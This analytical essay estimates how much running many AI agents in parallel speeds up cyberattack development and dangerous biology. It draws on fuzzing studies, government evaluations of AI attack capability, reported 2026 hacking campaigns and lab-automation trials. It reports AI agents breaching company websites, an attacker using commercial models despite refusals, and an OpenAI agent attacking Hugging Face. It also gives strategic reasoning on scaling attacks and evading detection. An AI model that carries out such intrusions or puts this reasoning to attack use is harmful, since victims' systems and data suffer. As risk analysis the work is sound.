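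Researchers can also get more from the same hardware by reducing the computation each experiment needs. Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion estimates that the computation needed to train a language model of a given ability halves about every six months. At that rate, the same chips could run four times as many equivalent experiments after a year. This helps only if experiments on models of the same ability remain useful. If researchers have to test their ideas on ever larger models, the extra computation may cancel out the savings.

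More chips can't replace good judgement when results have to come in sequence. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments per round. A researcher with a multiplier of 2.3 could, on average, do in a little over four rounds what would otherwise take ten. That would save nearly six hours if each round took an hour, or nearly six months if each took a month.

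## How far does it speed up the development of cyberattacks?

Cyberattack development resembles mathematics more than any other kind of dangerous research does, because agents can do and test the work on computers alone. The results are usually clear, such as whether a program crashes or an intruder gets in. There are also millions of possible targets, and work on one rarely has to wait for work on another.

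The field includes three activities, which divide among agents in different ways:

- Finding flaws means searching software for mistakes that an attacker could use. Thousands of agents can search different programs, or different parts of one program. They can work on their own copies of the software, so nobody sees them doing it.
- Building an attack means turning a flaw into something that works reliably. This is mostly a chain of trials in which each depends on the last, but several agents can try different approaches to the same flaw.
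- Running an operation means using an attack against real organizations. Agents can work on many targets at once, but inside each target they have to gain one level of access before they can try for the next.

### Known flaws and new flaws

Security researchers used many machines at once to search for software flaws long before AI agents existed. Their main method is fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and records the ones that make it crash. By 2020, Google was fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser alone. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how much adding machines helps. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time.

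Twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time. On a set of programs with known flaws, 512 machines would find in under a minute what took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding additional flaws within a fixed time took many more machines, since each doubling added only about as many flaws as the doubling before, and sometimes fewer. On Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines reached no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did.

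The explanation is an extension of the formula for repeated attempts. If a random input has probability pᵢ of triggering flaw i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is the sum, over all the flaws, of the chance of having triggered each one:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

A few flaws are easy to trigger and many are extremely rare, so multiplying the inputs brings only the next few within reach. Suppose each flaw is half as easy to trigger as the one before, and one machine finds about ten in a day:

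| Machines | Time to find those ten flaws | Flaws found in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | About 10 |
| 2 | 12 hours | About 11 |
| 32 | 45 minutes | About 15 |
| 1,024 | 84 seconds | About 20 |

Diminishing returns from adding machines can protect a defender who has already searched thoroughly. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then uses a hundred times as many, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more in a month. They put the chance of finding one with only twice Google's machines at about 15% or less. That looks too low, because five flaws per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling. Even so, the number of machines the attacker needs would rise very quickly with each further flaw.

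Böhme and Falk estimated the results for thousands of machines by rescaling time. They treated six hours on one machine as three hours on two, and assumed that machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead. Real clusters would do worse. In a small test with 32 real fuzzers, those that didn't share discoveries did little better than fuzzers that learn nothing from earlier inputs.

The exponential growth in the number of machines needed also depends on some flaws being much harder to find than others. If an attacker wants one particular flaw, doubling the machines almost doubles the chance of finding it, until success becomes likely. Copies are therefore much more useful for reproducing a flaw that somebody has already reported than for finding one that a large search has missed.

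### Do AI agents escape this law?

When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers about their results, several replied that building a better fuzzer would help more than buying machines. One pointed out that better methods can reduce the effort of finding a flaw by orders of magnitude. AI agents are a much larger change of method than a better fuzzer. They can read code, work out where a mistake is likely and test that part directly, whereas a fuzzer tests it only when a random input happens to reach it.

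*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) suggests that an agent's judgement matters more than how much it tests. Across 84 search campaigns on 12 parts of Windows, the number of distinct bugs found had almost no correlation (−0.04) with the number of functions the agents inspected, and only a weak one (0.29) with the number of tests they ran. The models Sol and GLM each ran about 13,000 tests, but Sol's caused 431 crashes and GLM's 76. Sol also found 4.6 times as many distinct bugs as Grok at about the same cost, roughly $4,000. That would be a large gain to get from adding fuzzing machines. However, these comparisons mix different models, so they don't show that another thousand tests by the same model would be useless.

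A better model makes every flaw easier to find. But for any one model, some flaws will still be easy to find and others nearly impossible, so additional copies should still bring steeply diminishing returns. Nobody has yet repeated Böhme and Falk's analysis with thousands of agents.

On narrower jobs, extra copies of a weak model can replace a strong one. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that gives agents a fixed list of possible flaws to check. On Pillow, an image-processing library, one run with the small model gpt-5-mini cost about $161, while one with GPT-5.5 cost about $900. Ten runs of the small model together covered 97% to 99% of what the stronger models reported, missing at most four findings from any one of them. The study covered only one program and did not test the findings on the running software, so they are unconfirmed. Still, it makes sense that copies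 help more here than in the Windows study, where each agent also had to decide where to look.

Repeating a search is useful because copies of the same model give inconsistent results. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gave each model the same task three times, and none produced the same results every time. For most of the models, the chance of finding a known flaw in a given run was comparable to a coin flip.

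Varying the model or its setup also helps. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and setup, each twice. Together, the runs found 776 distinct defects, 265 of which were security flaws. The most productive model averaged 312 findings per run, so even its average run missed more than half of the total. A team searching for flaws can keep every real one that any member finds, unlike a team that votes on a single answer.

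Clear tests are less common for mistakes in a program's rules, such as an online shop accepting the same discount twice. Nothing crashes, so an agent has to understand what the program was supposed to do. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) measured how well AI systems find these mistakes. Its main test included 1,584 attempts, each limited to 20 minutes and $5. Running them one at a time could take up to 22 days, but with enough parallel agents they could all finish within 20 minutes. The maximum cost is $7,920 either way.

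Another experiment gave the systems larger budgets on ten tasks. Eight of 139 attempts succeeded, and seven of the tasks remained unsolved. Five of the eight successes finished within the original limits, so another attempt of ordinary length could have been enough. The other three needed more time and money than those limits allowed.

### Longer attempts and more attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how success in cyberattack tasks depends on the token budget. Its main results come from giving one agent more tokens for a single attempt, which lets it follow a longer chain of steps and recover from mistakes. Adding copies instead gives more chances to succeed with chains of the same length.

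AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests run with the security company Irregular. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Fuzzers show a similar pattern, although they don't reason as the AI agent does. The agent solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

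AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The same 50 million tokens would allow 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. If the model had a 5% chance on every task, at least one of 25 independent attempts would succeed 72% of the time, well above the 30% that one long attempt might reach. But if the model always solved 5% of the tasks and never solved the others, 25 short attempts would still solve only 5%. The choice between one long attempt and many short ones therefore depends on whether the model fails by chance or because it runs out of tokens.

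According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour-long task to billions for a week-long one. On one simulated company network, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A thousand copies with 10 million tokens each would presumably have failed too, unless they could pass their progress to one another.

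AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI has estimated would take a human expert 14 to 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Better models made a larger difference. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, nearly a sixfold increase in 18 months. The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps.

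Later models finished both attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives these results for ten attempts each:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, updated version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None reported |

Repeated attempts are most valuable at this stage, when a model can do something but not reliably. At a 30% chance per attempt, ten copies working at once would have a 97% chance of at least one success. But ten trials are too few to measure the rate accurately. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

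Beyond a certain budget per attempt, several fresh attempts are also better value than one longer one. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is very high for tiny budgets, because almost every attempt fails, and falls as the budget grows. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go mostly to agents that have already made a fatal mistake.

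These tests show what agents can do in favourable conditions, since both networks were small and undefended and the agents started with access to them. But Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the completion rates probably understate what the best models can do now.

### The attack on HAWK

Some of the most important attack research looks for weaknesses in cryptography, which requires no network. HAWK, the proposed signature standard, was meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times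 easier. HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. It was not yet in use, so the attack endangered no real systems.

The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, or roughly $1,700 an hour. At the earlier rough estimate of $14 an agent-hour, that would pay for about 120 agents running continuously. The actual number could have been much smaller, because Mythos Preview may have cost more per token and agents that reread very long texts cost more to run. The budget is consistent with dozens of agents working in parallel, but is too small for a team the size of OpenAI's on Navier–Stokes.

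The HAWK result therefore shows that serious attack research doesn't need a large team of people or an enormous number of agents. We can't tell from it how much time the AI saved. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, but they were presumably also doing other work, and we don't know how long one of them would have needed to find the same weakness.

### Campaigns in 2026

Real attackers have mostly used parallel AI instances to reach more targets. The campaign with the best published figures began on September 25, 2026, when a Chinese-speaking hacker set AI agents to attack shopping websites in four countries. In about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and breached more than 100 companies, according to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. The hacker wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters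 of instructions, and the agents did almost everything else.

Snorre Fagerland, the security researcher who discovered the campaign, estimated that it used about $5,000 worth of tokens. That is about $4 per site tried and $50 per company breached. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours.

The report doesn't give the number of agents running, but these figures allow a rough estimate. One hundred successes at 23 hours each total 2,300 hours, so fitting them into three weeks would have required about five break-ins at a time, even with no failures. If every failed attempt also took 23 hours, the total would be 27,600 hours, which would have required about 55 at a time. Attacking the sites one after another would have taken the hacker between three months and just over three years. The parallel campaign took three weeks, though each breach still took about a day.

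Other reports give some idea of the range:

| Campaign | Reported result | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking extortionists, August | 7 organizations breached | None given |
| Credit card theft, September | 25 companies breached and at least 600,000 card records stolen | None given |
| Attack on OpenCode, October | 1.4% of users affected | At least 48 hours |
| Mass theft of login details | Number of victims not given | Under 6 hours to plan, build and carry out |

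The accounts of the two campaigns at the top come from the security firm Gambit, as Claims Journal reports. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attack on OpenCode, a coding platform, in which some users lost as much as $1,700. The six-hour campaign appears in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, which reports that one attacker used several agents to work at a scale more typical of larger, better-funded groups. None of these accounts includes the number of agents involved or the time the same campaign would have taken without them, so the speed-up can't be calculated from them.

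In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from simple prompts to systems that run several agents. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) summarizes the report's main case, in which Russian-speaking hackers built a system that responds to new security fixes by preparing attacks on software that doesn't have them yet, then carries out the attacks by itself. Stolen data suggested the system had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's analysts believe this was the first attack with no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion.

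Google also counted 22 zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) in use by attackers in August 2026. The count was 11 per month earlier that year and averaged eight per month in 2025. The increase is consistent with AI helping attackers find new flaws, but August is only one month, and the count doesn't show who found the flaws or how. Better detection could account for part of the increase.

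Many attempts can also produce very little. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed attacks on them appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. The people who published them had evidently skipped the quick tests that make this field so suitable for agents. The hundreds of attempts on the same two flaws also show how much work rival attackers can duplicate.

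### Noise, detection and access

An agent can search its own copy of a program a million times without anyone noticing, but each attempt on somebody else's network leaves traces. According to Otto, Google found that automated tools give up stealth for speed and leave evidence that is easy to notice.

Detection weakens the case for repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt on a target succeeds with probability s, and each failure has probability d of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. If the attacker makes one attempt after another, the chance of ever succeeding is:

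s / (s + (1 − s)d)

| Chance per attempt | No detection | 5% of failures noticed | 20% of failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 90% | 68% |
| 1% | 100% | 17% | 5% |

Enough attempts will eventually succeed against any target where success is possible, provided nobody detects them. When defenders can detect attacks, an attacker with only a 1% chance per attempt will usually be caught before succeeding. Making all the attempts at once might get one through before anyone reacts, but a hundred simultaneous intruders are much easier to notice than one. Copies therefore help most against large numbers of poorly monitored targets. A better model or a quieter method should help more against a single well-defended target. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations, which should show how much difference those defences make.

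Agents also need a way into the target, and a breached website may not lead to anything valuable. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the September campaign took, and one of its victims, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the affected site held only product support information. Some important systems aren't connected to the internet, so copies can't reach them without a person's help.

Attackers also need access to a capable model. *Discovery or Memorization?* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its scheduled attempts in the extended experiment, even though the purpose was research. But such refusals don't stop every attacker. The hacker in the September campaign used Anthropic's Claude Code alongside models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

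### Defenders can run copies too

A program's developers can run the same searches as an attacker, and they can start before releasing it. They have the source code, and nobody locks them out after a failed attempt. Böhme and Falk's law also favours them, because a large early search removes the flaws that are easy to find and leaves an attacker with only those that take much more searching. However, most software within an attacker's reach has probably never had such a search, and even a short one would find many flaws in it. Defenders can therefore improve security with little effort, but until they do, attackers can easily find victims.

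A thorough search with one model may still leave flaws that another can find. In the test of 24 combinations, each missed many of the flaws that the others found. Defenders should therefore search with several models, but each additional search produces false reports that somebody has to rule out. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* found that the rate of false reports varied substantially between models.

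Fixing flaws is harder to speed up than finding them. Somebody has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and release it, and then every organization that uses the software has to install it. If agents found 265 flaws overnight and the maintainers could fix five a week, the last fix would come out about a year later. Agents can help write and test fixes, but a hospital or a factory may still have to wait until it can safely switch a system off to install them.

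Publishing a fix also tells attackers that a flaw exists, which puts them in the favourable position where twice as many copies can find it in half the time. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that the interval between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in attacks fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. An invented example shows what copies might do to this race. Suppose building an attack from a published fix takes one agent 200 hours of trials that can run in any order, and an organization takes five days to install the fix:

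| Attacking agents | Time to build the attack | Time the organization is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 hours | None |
| 10 | 20 hours | 100 hours |
| 100 | 2 hours | 118 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | Nearly 120 hours |

The first 100 agents lengthen the exposure greatly, but the next 900 add less than two hours. With 100 or more agents, the length depends almost entirely on how quickly the organization installs the fix. Cutting installation from five days to one would remove about four days of exposure against either 100 or 1,000 agents. In practice, some of the attacker's trials would depend on earlier ones, so the gain from adding agents would level off even sooner.

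Defenders can also use agents to respond to an attack in progress, if they have a model that will help. When an OpenAI agent attacked the development platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first asked a closed model for help, Forlini reports, but the model's safeguards made it refuse. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help fend off the attack. A company that hasn't arranged access to such a model in advance could lose much of its response time while the attacker's copies keep working.

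## How far does it speed up dangerous biology?

Dangerous biology, meaning research that could help someone spread disease deliberately, depends on laboratory work as much as medicine does. AI agents can test a cyberattack program in minutes, but testing a biological design requires a wet lab. Most of the public evidence comes from harmless experiments, and it suggests that running more copies of an AI greatly speeds up reading and planning but does little to shorten the wait for experiments.

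### What sets the pace in a laboratory

Adding more AI instances doesn't make living things grow faster. To map how genes affect the mouse brain, Shi, Korshunova and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*, disrupted genes in 74 mice and waited three to four weeks before collecting the brains. They would have waited just as long however many mice they used and however many AI instances helped them plan.

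Ordinary laboratory work also involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a test of 100 routine tasks. Suppose a project has five steps in a row, each of which takes a week and works half the time. On average, the project would take ten weeks rather than five. Better advice that raised the success rate to 80% would cut this to just over six weeks. Making four attempts at each step in parallel would cut it to 5.3 weeks, but would need four times the bench space, materials and skilled staff. It also wouldn't help if one bad batch of ingredients spoiled all four attempts.

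A laboratory may have to wait for a delivery, a free machine or the one person who knows how to use it. Starting more AI instances doesn't provide any of these.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. The next round of tests has to wait for the results, which may not settle the question. In the production function for biology, experiments have a large weight and few substitutes.

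### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

The best documented example of AI running its own experiments is a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company whose robots carry out experiments that customers order through software. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make a harmless fluorescent protein, using machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures of ingredients, robots made and tested them on plates that hold hundreds of tiny samples, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

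The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures on over 580 plates. The best mixture reduced the cost of a gram of protein from $698 to $422, a 40% improvement on the previous record. But the work took six months, because it needed six rounds:

| Round | Plates | What people changed during or before the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Reformulated ingredients to make the robots' measurements more accurate |
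| 2 | 32 | Gave GPT-5 the first results |
| 3 | 64 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Gave GPT-5 web access, a computer, more data and the previous record holders' paper, and improved the cell extract and DNA |
| 5 | 62 | Kept much the same approach |
| 6 | 128 | Chose designs by a new scoring method |

The samples usually incubated for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. If all the plates in a round had run together, the six incubations would have taken five to seven and a half days of the six months.

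Smith and colleagues don't break down the rest of the time, but they describe a lot of human work. On some early plates, identical samples differed by more than 40%. Staff changed several of the solutions and tested them by hand, which brought the typical variation down to 17%. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so repetition alone would have required about five and a half times as many samples for the same improvement. Staff also had to buy the ingredients GPT-5 asked for, and most of the enzymes it suggested weren't for sale.

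With a thousand copies of GPT-5, the project might have finished nearly a week sooner. The team had the model write about twice as many plate designs as it needed, because some failed an automatic check. That makes about 960 designs for the 480 plates in the six rounds. If each design took ten minutes, a single instance writing them one after another would have taken 160 hours, or nearly a week. A thousand copies could have written the designs for each round in ten minutes, and those for the whole project in an hour.

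| | One copy writes the designs | A thousand copies write them |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory as it was | 182 days | 175 days |
| A laboratory that returns each round in two days | 19 days | 12 days |

In the real laboratory, the extra copies would have made the project only 4% faster. In a faster laboratory, they save the same week, but that makes the project almost 1.6 times as fast. Copies become more valuable as laboratories get faster. The bottom row is optimistic because it allows no time for people to fix the materials. The estimated saving from copies is probably too high as well, because the team could already run several instances at once.

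There is little sign that more copies would have produced better designs. In the first three rounds, the team had another model play a senior scientist and score the designs before choosing which to run. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in the two rounds when the team chose designs at random. Only two of the 480 plates had basic design flaws, so extra copies checking for mistakes would have had few of these to catch.

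The largest jump in performance came in the fourth round, which used fewer plates than the third. The team gave GPT-5 better tools, information and materials, none of which required more instances. Because these changes came at the same time, we can't tell which mattered most.

The result is also narrow. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the record applies to one protein and one production system, and that people still had to oversee improvements to the method and handle the ingredients. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six, and a second test detected nine.

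### Nearly 2,000 agents and one set of mouse brains

Copies can do much more once the experiments are over. In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research ran 1,946 agents on the mouse-brain data from Shi and colleagues, which covers 1,947 disrupted genes and 7.7 million cells. In 32 minutes, the agents compared the effects of each disruption with the scientific literature and suggested biological explanations. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presents this as a way to find the next experiment worth doing.

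The researchers estimated that a person would need several months to a year to work through the same material. They assumed reading times rather than timing anyone, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026). The comparison also combines the effects of using AI and of using many copies. If all 1,946 agents worked for the full 32 minutes, that comes to about 1,040 hours, so one agent could have done the same work in about 43 days. At the earlier rough figure of $14 an hour, the work would cost about $14,500 either way.

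Experts compared 20 of the team's reports with reports by a single agent, without knowing which was which. They preferred the team's version in 45 of 60 judgements and the single agent's in 10, with five ties. These preferences don't show that the explanations in the reports were right. In the largest test, the team cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. That gap probably reflects how much the agents read in total as well as how they divided the work. A single agent that kept reading for 43 days might have closed much of it.

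Only laboratory tests can show that, and the agents couldn't start until the mouse experiments had finished, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) notes. PerturbAI says it took months to generate the data, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Suppose it took four months, and that testing the best leads takes another four:

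| Who analyses the data | Time for the analysis | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 6 months | 14 months |
| One agent | 43 days | 9.4 months |
| 1,946 agents | 32 minutes | 8 months |

AI makes this invented project 1.75 times as fast as it would be with a human analyst. Most of that gain comes from the first agent, and the other 1,945 together speed the project up by a further factor of about 1.2.

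Other large teams of agents have also worked on existing data. 爱范儿's *AI新药摸到返老还童门槛* (2026), a Chinese technology article, reports that Anthropic had about 950 agents search DNA databases for unusual enzymes. In 21 hours, they collected more than 200,000 enzymes and narrowed these to 20 candidates, one of which belonged to a system that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The agents used 210 million tokens. One agent would need about 25 days to write that much at Claude Fable 5.2's speed, so running them in parallel saved a little over three weeks. People then did all the laboratory work, and they still don't know what the system does.

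Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* describes how 37,000 agents analyzed 55,984 past drug trials, linking features of a drug's target to the drug's progress and side effects. The agents found a pattern in less than a week, but only because people had already spent years running the trials. The resulting hypotheses also need further testing.

### Can AI replace laboratory experience?

Beginners have a different problem, because a plan is of little use to someone who can't carry out the experiment. The largest test of whether AI helps beginners do lab work is a trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little lab experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

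The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks used a harmless virus to model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants had safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

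Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). But the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks in the full trial. They did best at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, and they got there about six days sooner. They were also more likely to reach each of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, except one.

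Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made participants about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

The trial was too small to answer its main question because the work turned out to be much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested the tasks separately, so real projects would be harder for a beginner. But the trial used AI models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help much more.

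The trial recorded how much each person used AI, though it didn't vary the number of AI instances. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. People who are struggling may ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that a thousand instances would help a beginner much more than one, and a beginner can follow only one set of instructions at a time.

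A smaller laboratory trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues in 2025, with ten novices, also ended without a clear result.

### Why tests on computers show larger gains

Another study from February 2026 seems to contradict the Active Site trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

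The two studies measured different things. A correct answer is enough to succeed at a computer task, but in a laboratory a person still has to turn it into a series of correct actions. The AI models did better on the computer tasks alone than with a novice's help, which suggests that the novices mostly hindered them, but a model can't simply take over from a novice in a laboratory.

Beginners also have trouble noticing bad advice. The models in the Active Site trial often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have spotted the errors. Experts also usually write the questions in biology tests and describe the problem in the right technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know which detail to mention.

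Help with one task is also worth less when people must complete several. More than half the internet group learned to grow cells, but fewer than 7% finished all three core tasks. Even if AI had enabled everyone to grow cells, only about 12% would have finished all three, assuming that success at one task doesn't affect success at the others. The other two tasks held people back more, and AI didn't clearly help with those.

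Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising because nobody can write all of it down. Someone can read an accurate description of healthy cells and still not recognize them under a microscope. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because videos show things that are hard to convey in writing. But tacit knowledge isn't always as big an obstacle as experts think. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, but 55% of the internet group managed it.

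### The record of weapons programmes

Past weapons programmes suggest that money and staff don't quickly make up for missing experience. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for decades and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. The American one ran from 1943 to 1969 and had several thousand staff at its wartime peak. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such programmes depended heavily on tacit knowledge and on managers who kept experienced people working together.

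Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had plenty of money and several members with scientific training. It tried to develop biological weapons for about five years, until 1995. These attempts caused no known deaths, though its chemical weapons did kill people. In 2001, anthrax letters sent through the American mail killed five people. The FBI concluded that one government scientist, who had worked at an Army research institute for about two decades, was responsible. A scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove this. If the FBI was right, one person with the relevant experience carried out a deadlier biological attack than a wealthy organization without it.

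These cases are only rough guides to what AI copies could do. The Soviet and American totals include factory workers, soldiers and administrators, so we can't use them to estimate how many researchers a single weapon needs. Aum Shinrikyo was badly managed and had to work in secret, and better advice might have corrected some of its mistakes. Laboratory equipment and services have also become much easier to buy since then. But the cases suggest that the number of advisers a group has, which AI copies would increase, is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed.

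### Laboratories for hire

An automated laboratory could provide the hands-on skill that a beginner lacks. OpenAI argues that repeated design and testing is the bottleneck in much of biology, and that such laboratories are built to remove it. If they become cheap and common, tacit knowledge may matter much less, because a laboratory's owner only has to build it into the machines once.

In the Ginkgo project, robots ran thousands of experiments with little help, but Ginkgo's staff prepared the ingredients, loaded the machines and wrote all the programs that controlled them. GPT-5 could only fill in the details of one type of experiment, within limits that people had set. It didn't have to invent a new procedure or make one work, which are the tasks a beginner would need the most help with.

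Hiring a laboratory also means letting another company see the order. Its staff can refuse the work if they recognize it as suspicious, so this route is riskier for a terrorist group than for a state that can build its own laboratory.

AI copies can also overload a laboratory that many customers share. Incubations in the Ginkgo project grew from 20 hours to as many as 30 when the laboratory was busy. If thousands of agents working for other customers could order experiments, waits for a free machine would probably lengthen until the laboratory raised its prices or bought more robots.

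### Wider rounds

A laboratory that can't shorten a round of experiments may be able to test more in it. Shi and colleagues tested all 1,947 genes in the same 74 mice, with a single three-week wait. Testing the genes one after another, with a three-week wait for each, would have taken 112 years. Their speed-up was far larger than any that an AI team has achieved in a laboratory.

The gain came from a better experimental method and years of work on it, though AI copies might help scientists invent more methods like this. Copies would also help design so many tests and interpret the results, as the 1,946 agents did. But a round of tests, however large, can only answer questions that somebody already knows to ask. Finding out what to do about a surprising result still takes another round.

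Testing more mixtures in each round also costs more. Smith and colleagues say that materials, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory. Testing a hundred times as many mixtures in each Ginkgo round would have taken 48,000 plates instead of 480. If the quality of mixtures follows a bell curve, the best one would improve by only about one standard deviation, as in the earlier calculation for ideas. More AI copies can't make the plates cheaper, though better designs could reduce the number needed.

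Testing many candidates in each round is also of little use if the tests don't predict what happens outside the laboratory. Mass screening, for example, didn't stop the decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending, known as Eroom's law.

### Simulation instead of tests

If software could predict the result of an experiment, copies could run as many virtual experiments as their owner could pay for, and biology would become more like cyberattack development. Software can already make such predictions for some questions. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes well enough to replace many laboratory measurements. But it learned from a very large public collection of measured shapes, and few other biological questions have comparable data.

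The Ginkgo results show that a simulator may need to account for details as small as the choice of container. The lowest-cost mixture produced about 3 grams of protein per litre in small tubes, but only 0.29 grams in the tiny wells of the plates. Another mixture produced slightly less in the tubes, at 2.8 grams, and much more in the wells, at 0.78 grams, although its results there varied widely. The researchers think the difference between containers was probably due to how much oxygen reached the samples. If changing the container can change which mixture is best, a simulator that leaves out such details could lead a thousand copies to pursue the wrong one.

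Even a poor simulator could save time by ruling out designs that are certain to fail. If a project needs ten three-week rounds of experiments and simulation makes four of them unnecessary, the project takes 18 weeks instead of 30. But a project that uses unfamiliar materials would first have to run many of the experiments needed to build and check the simulator.

### Do experts gain more than beginners?

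Someone who already has laboratory skills may get much more out of AI. Experts can ask precise questions, reject bad advice and carry out good advice. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their results differ from reports of AI helping trained researchers.

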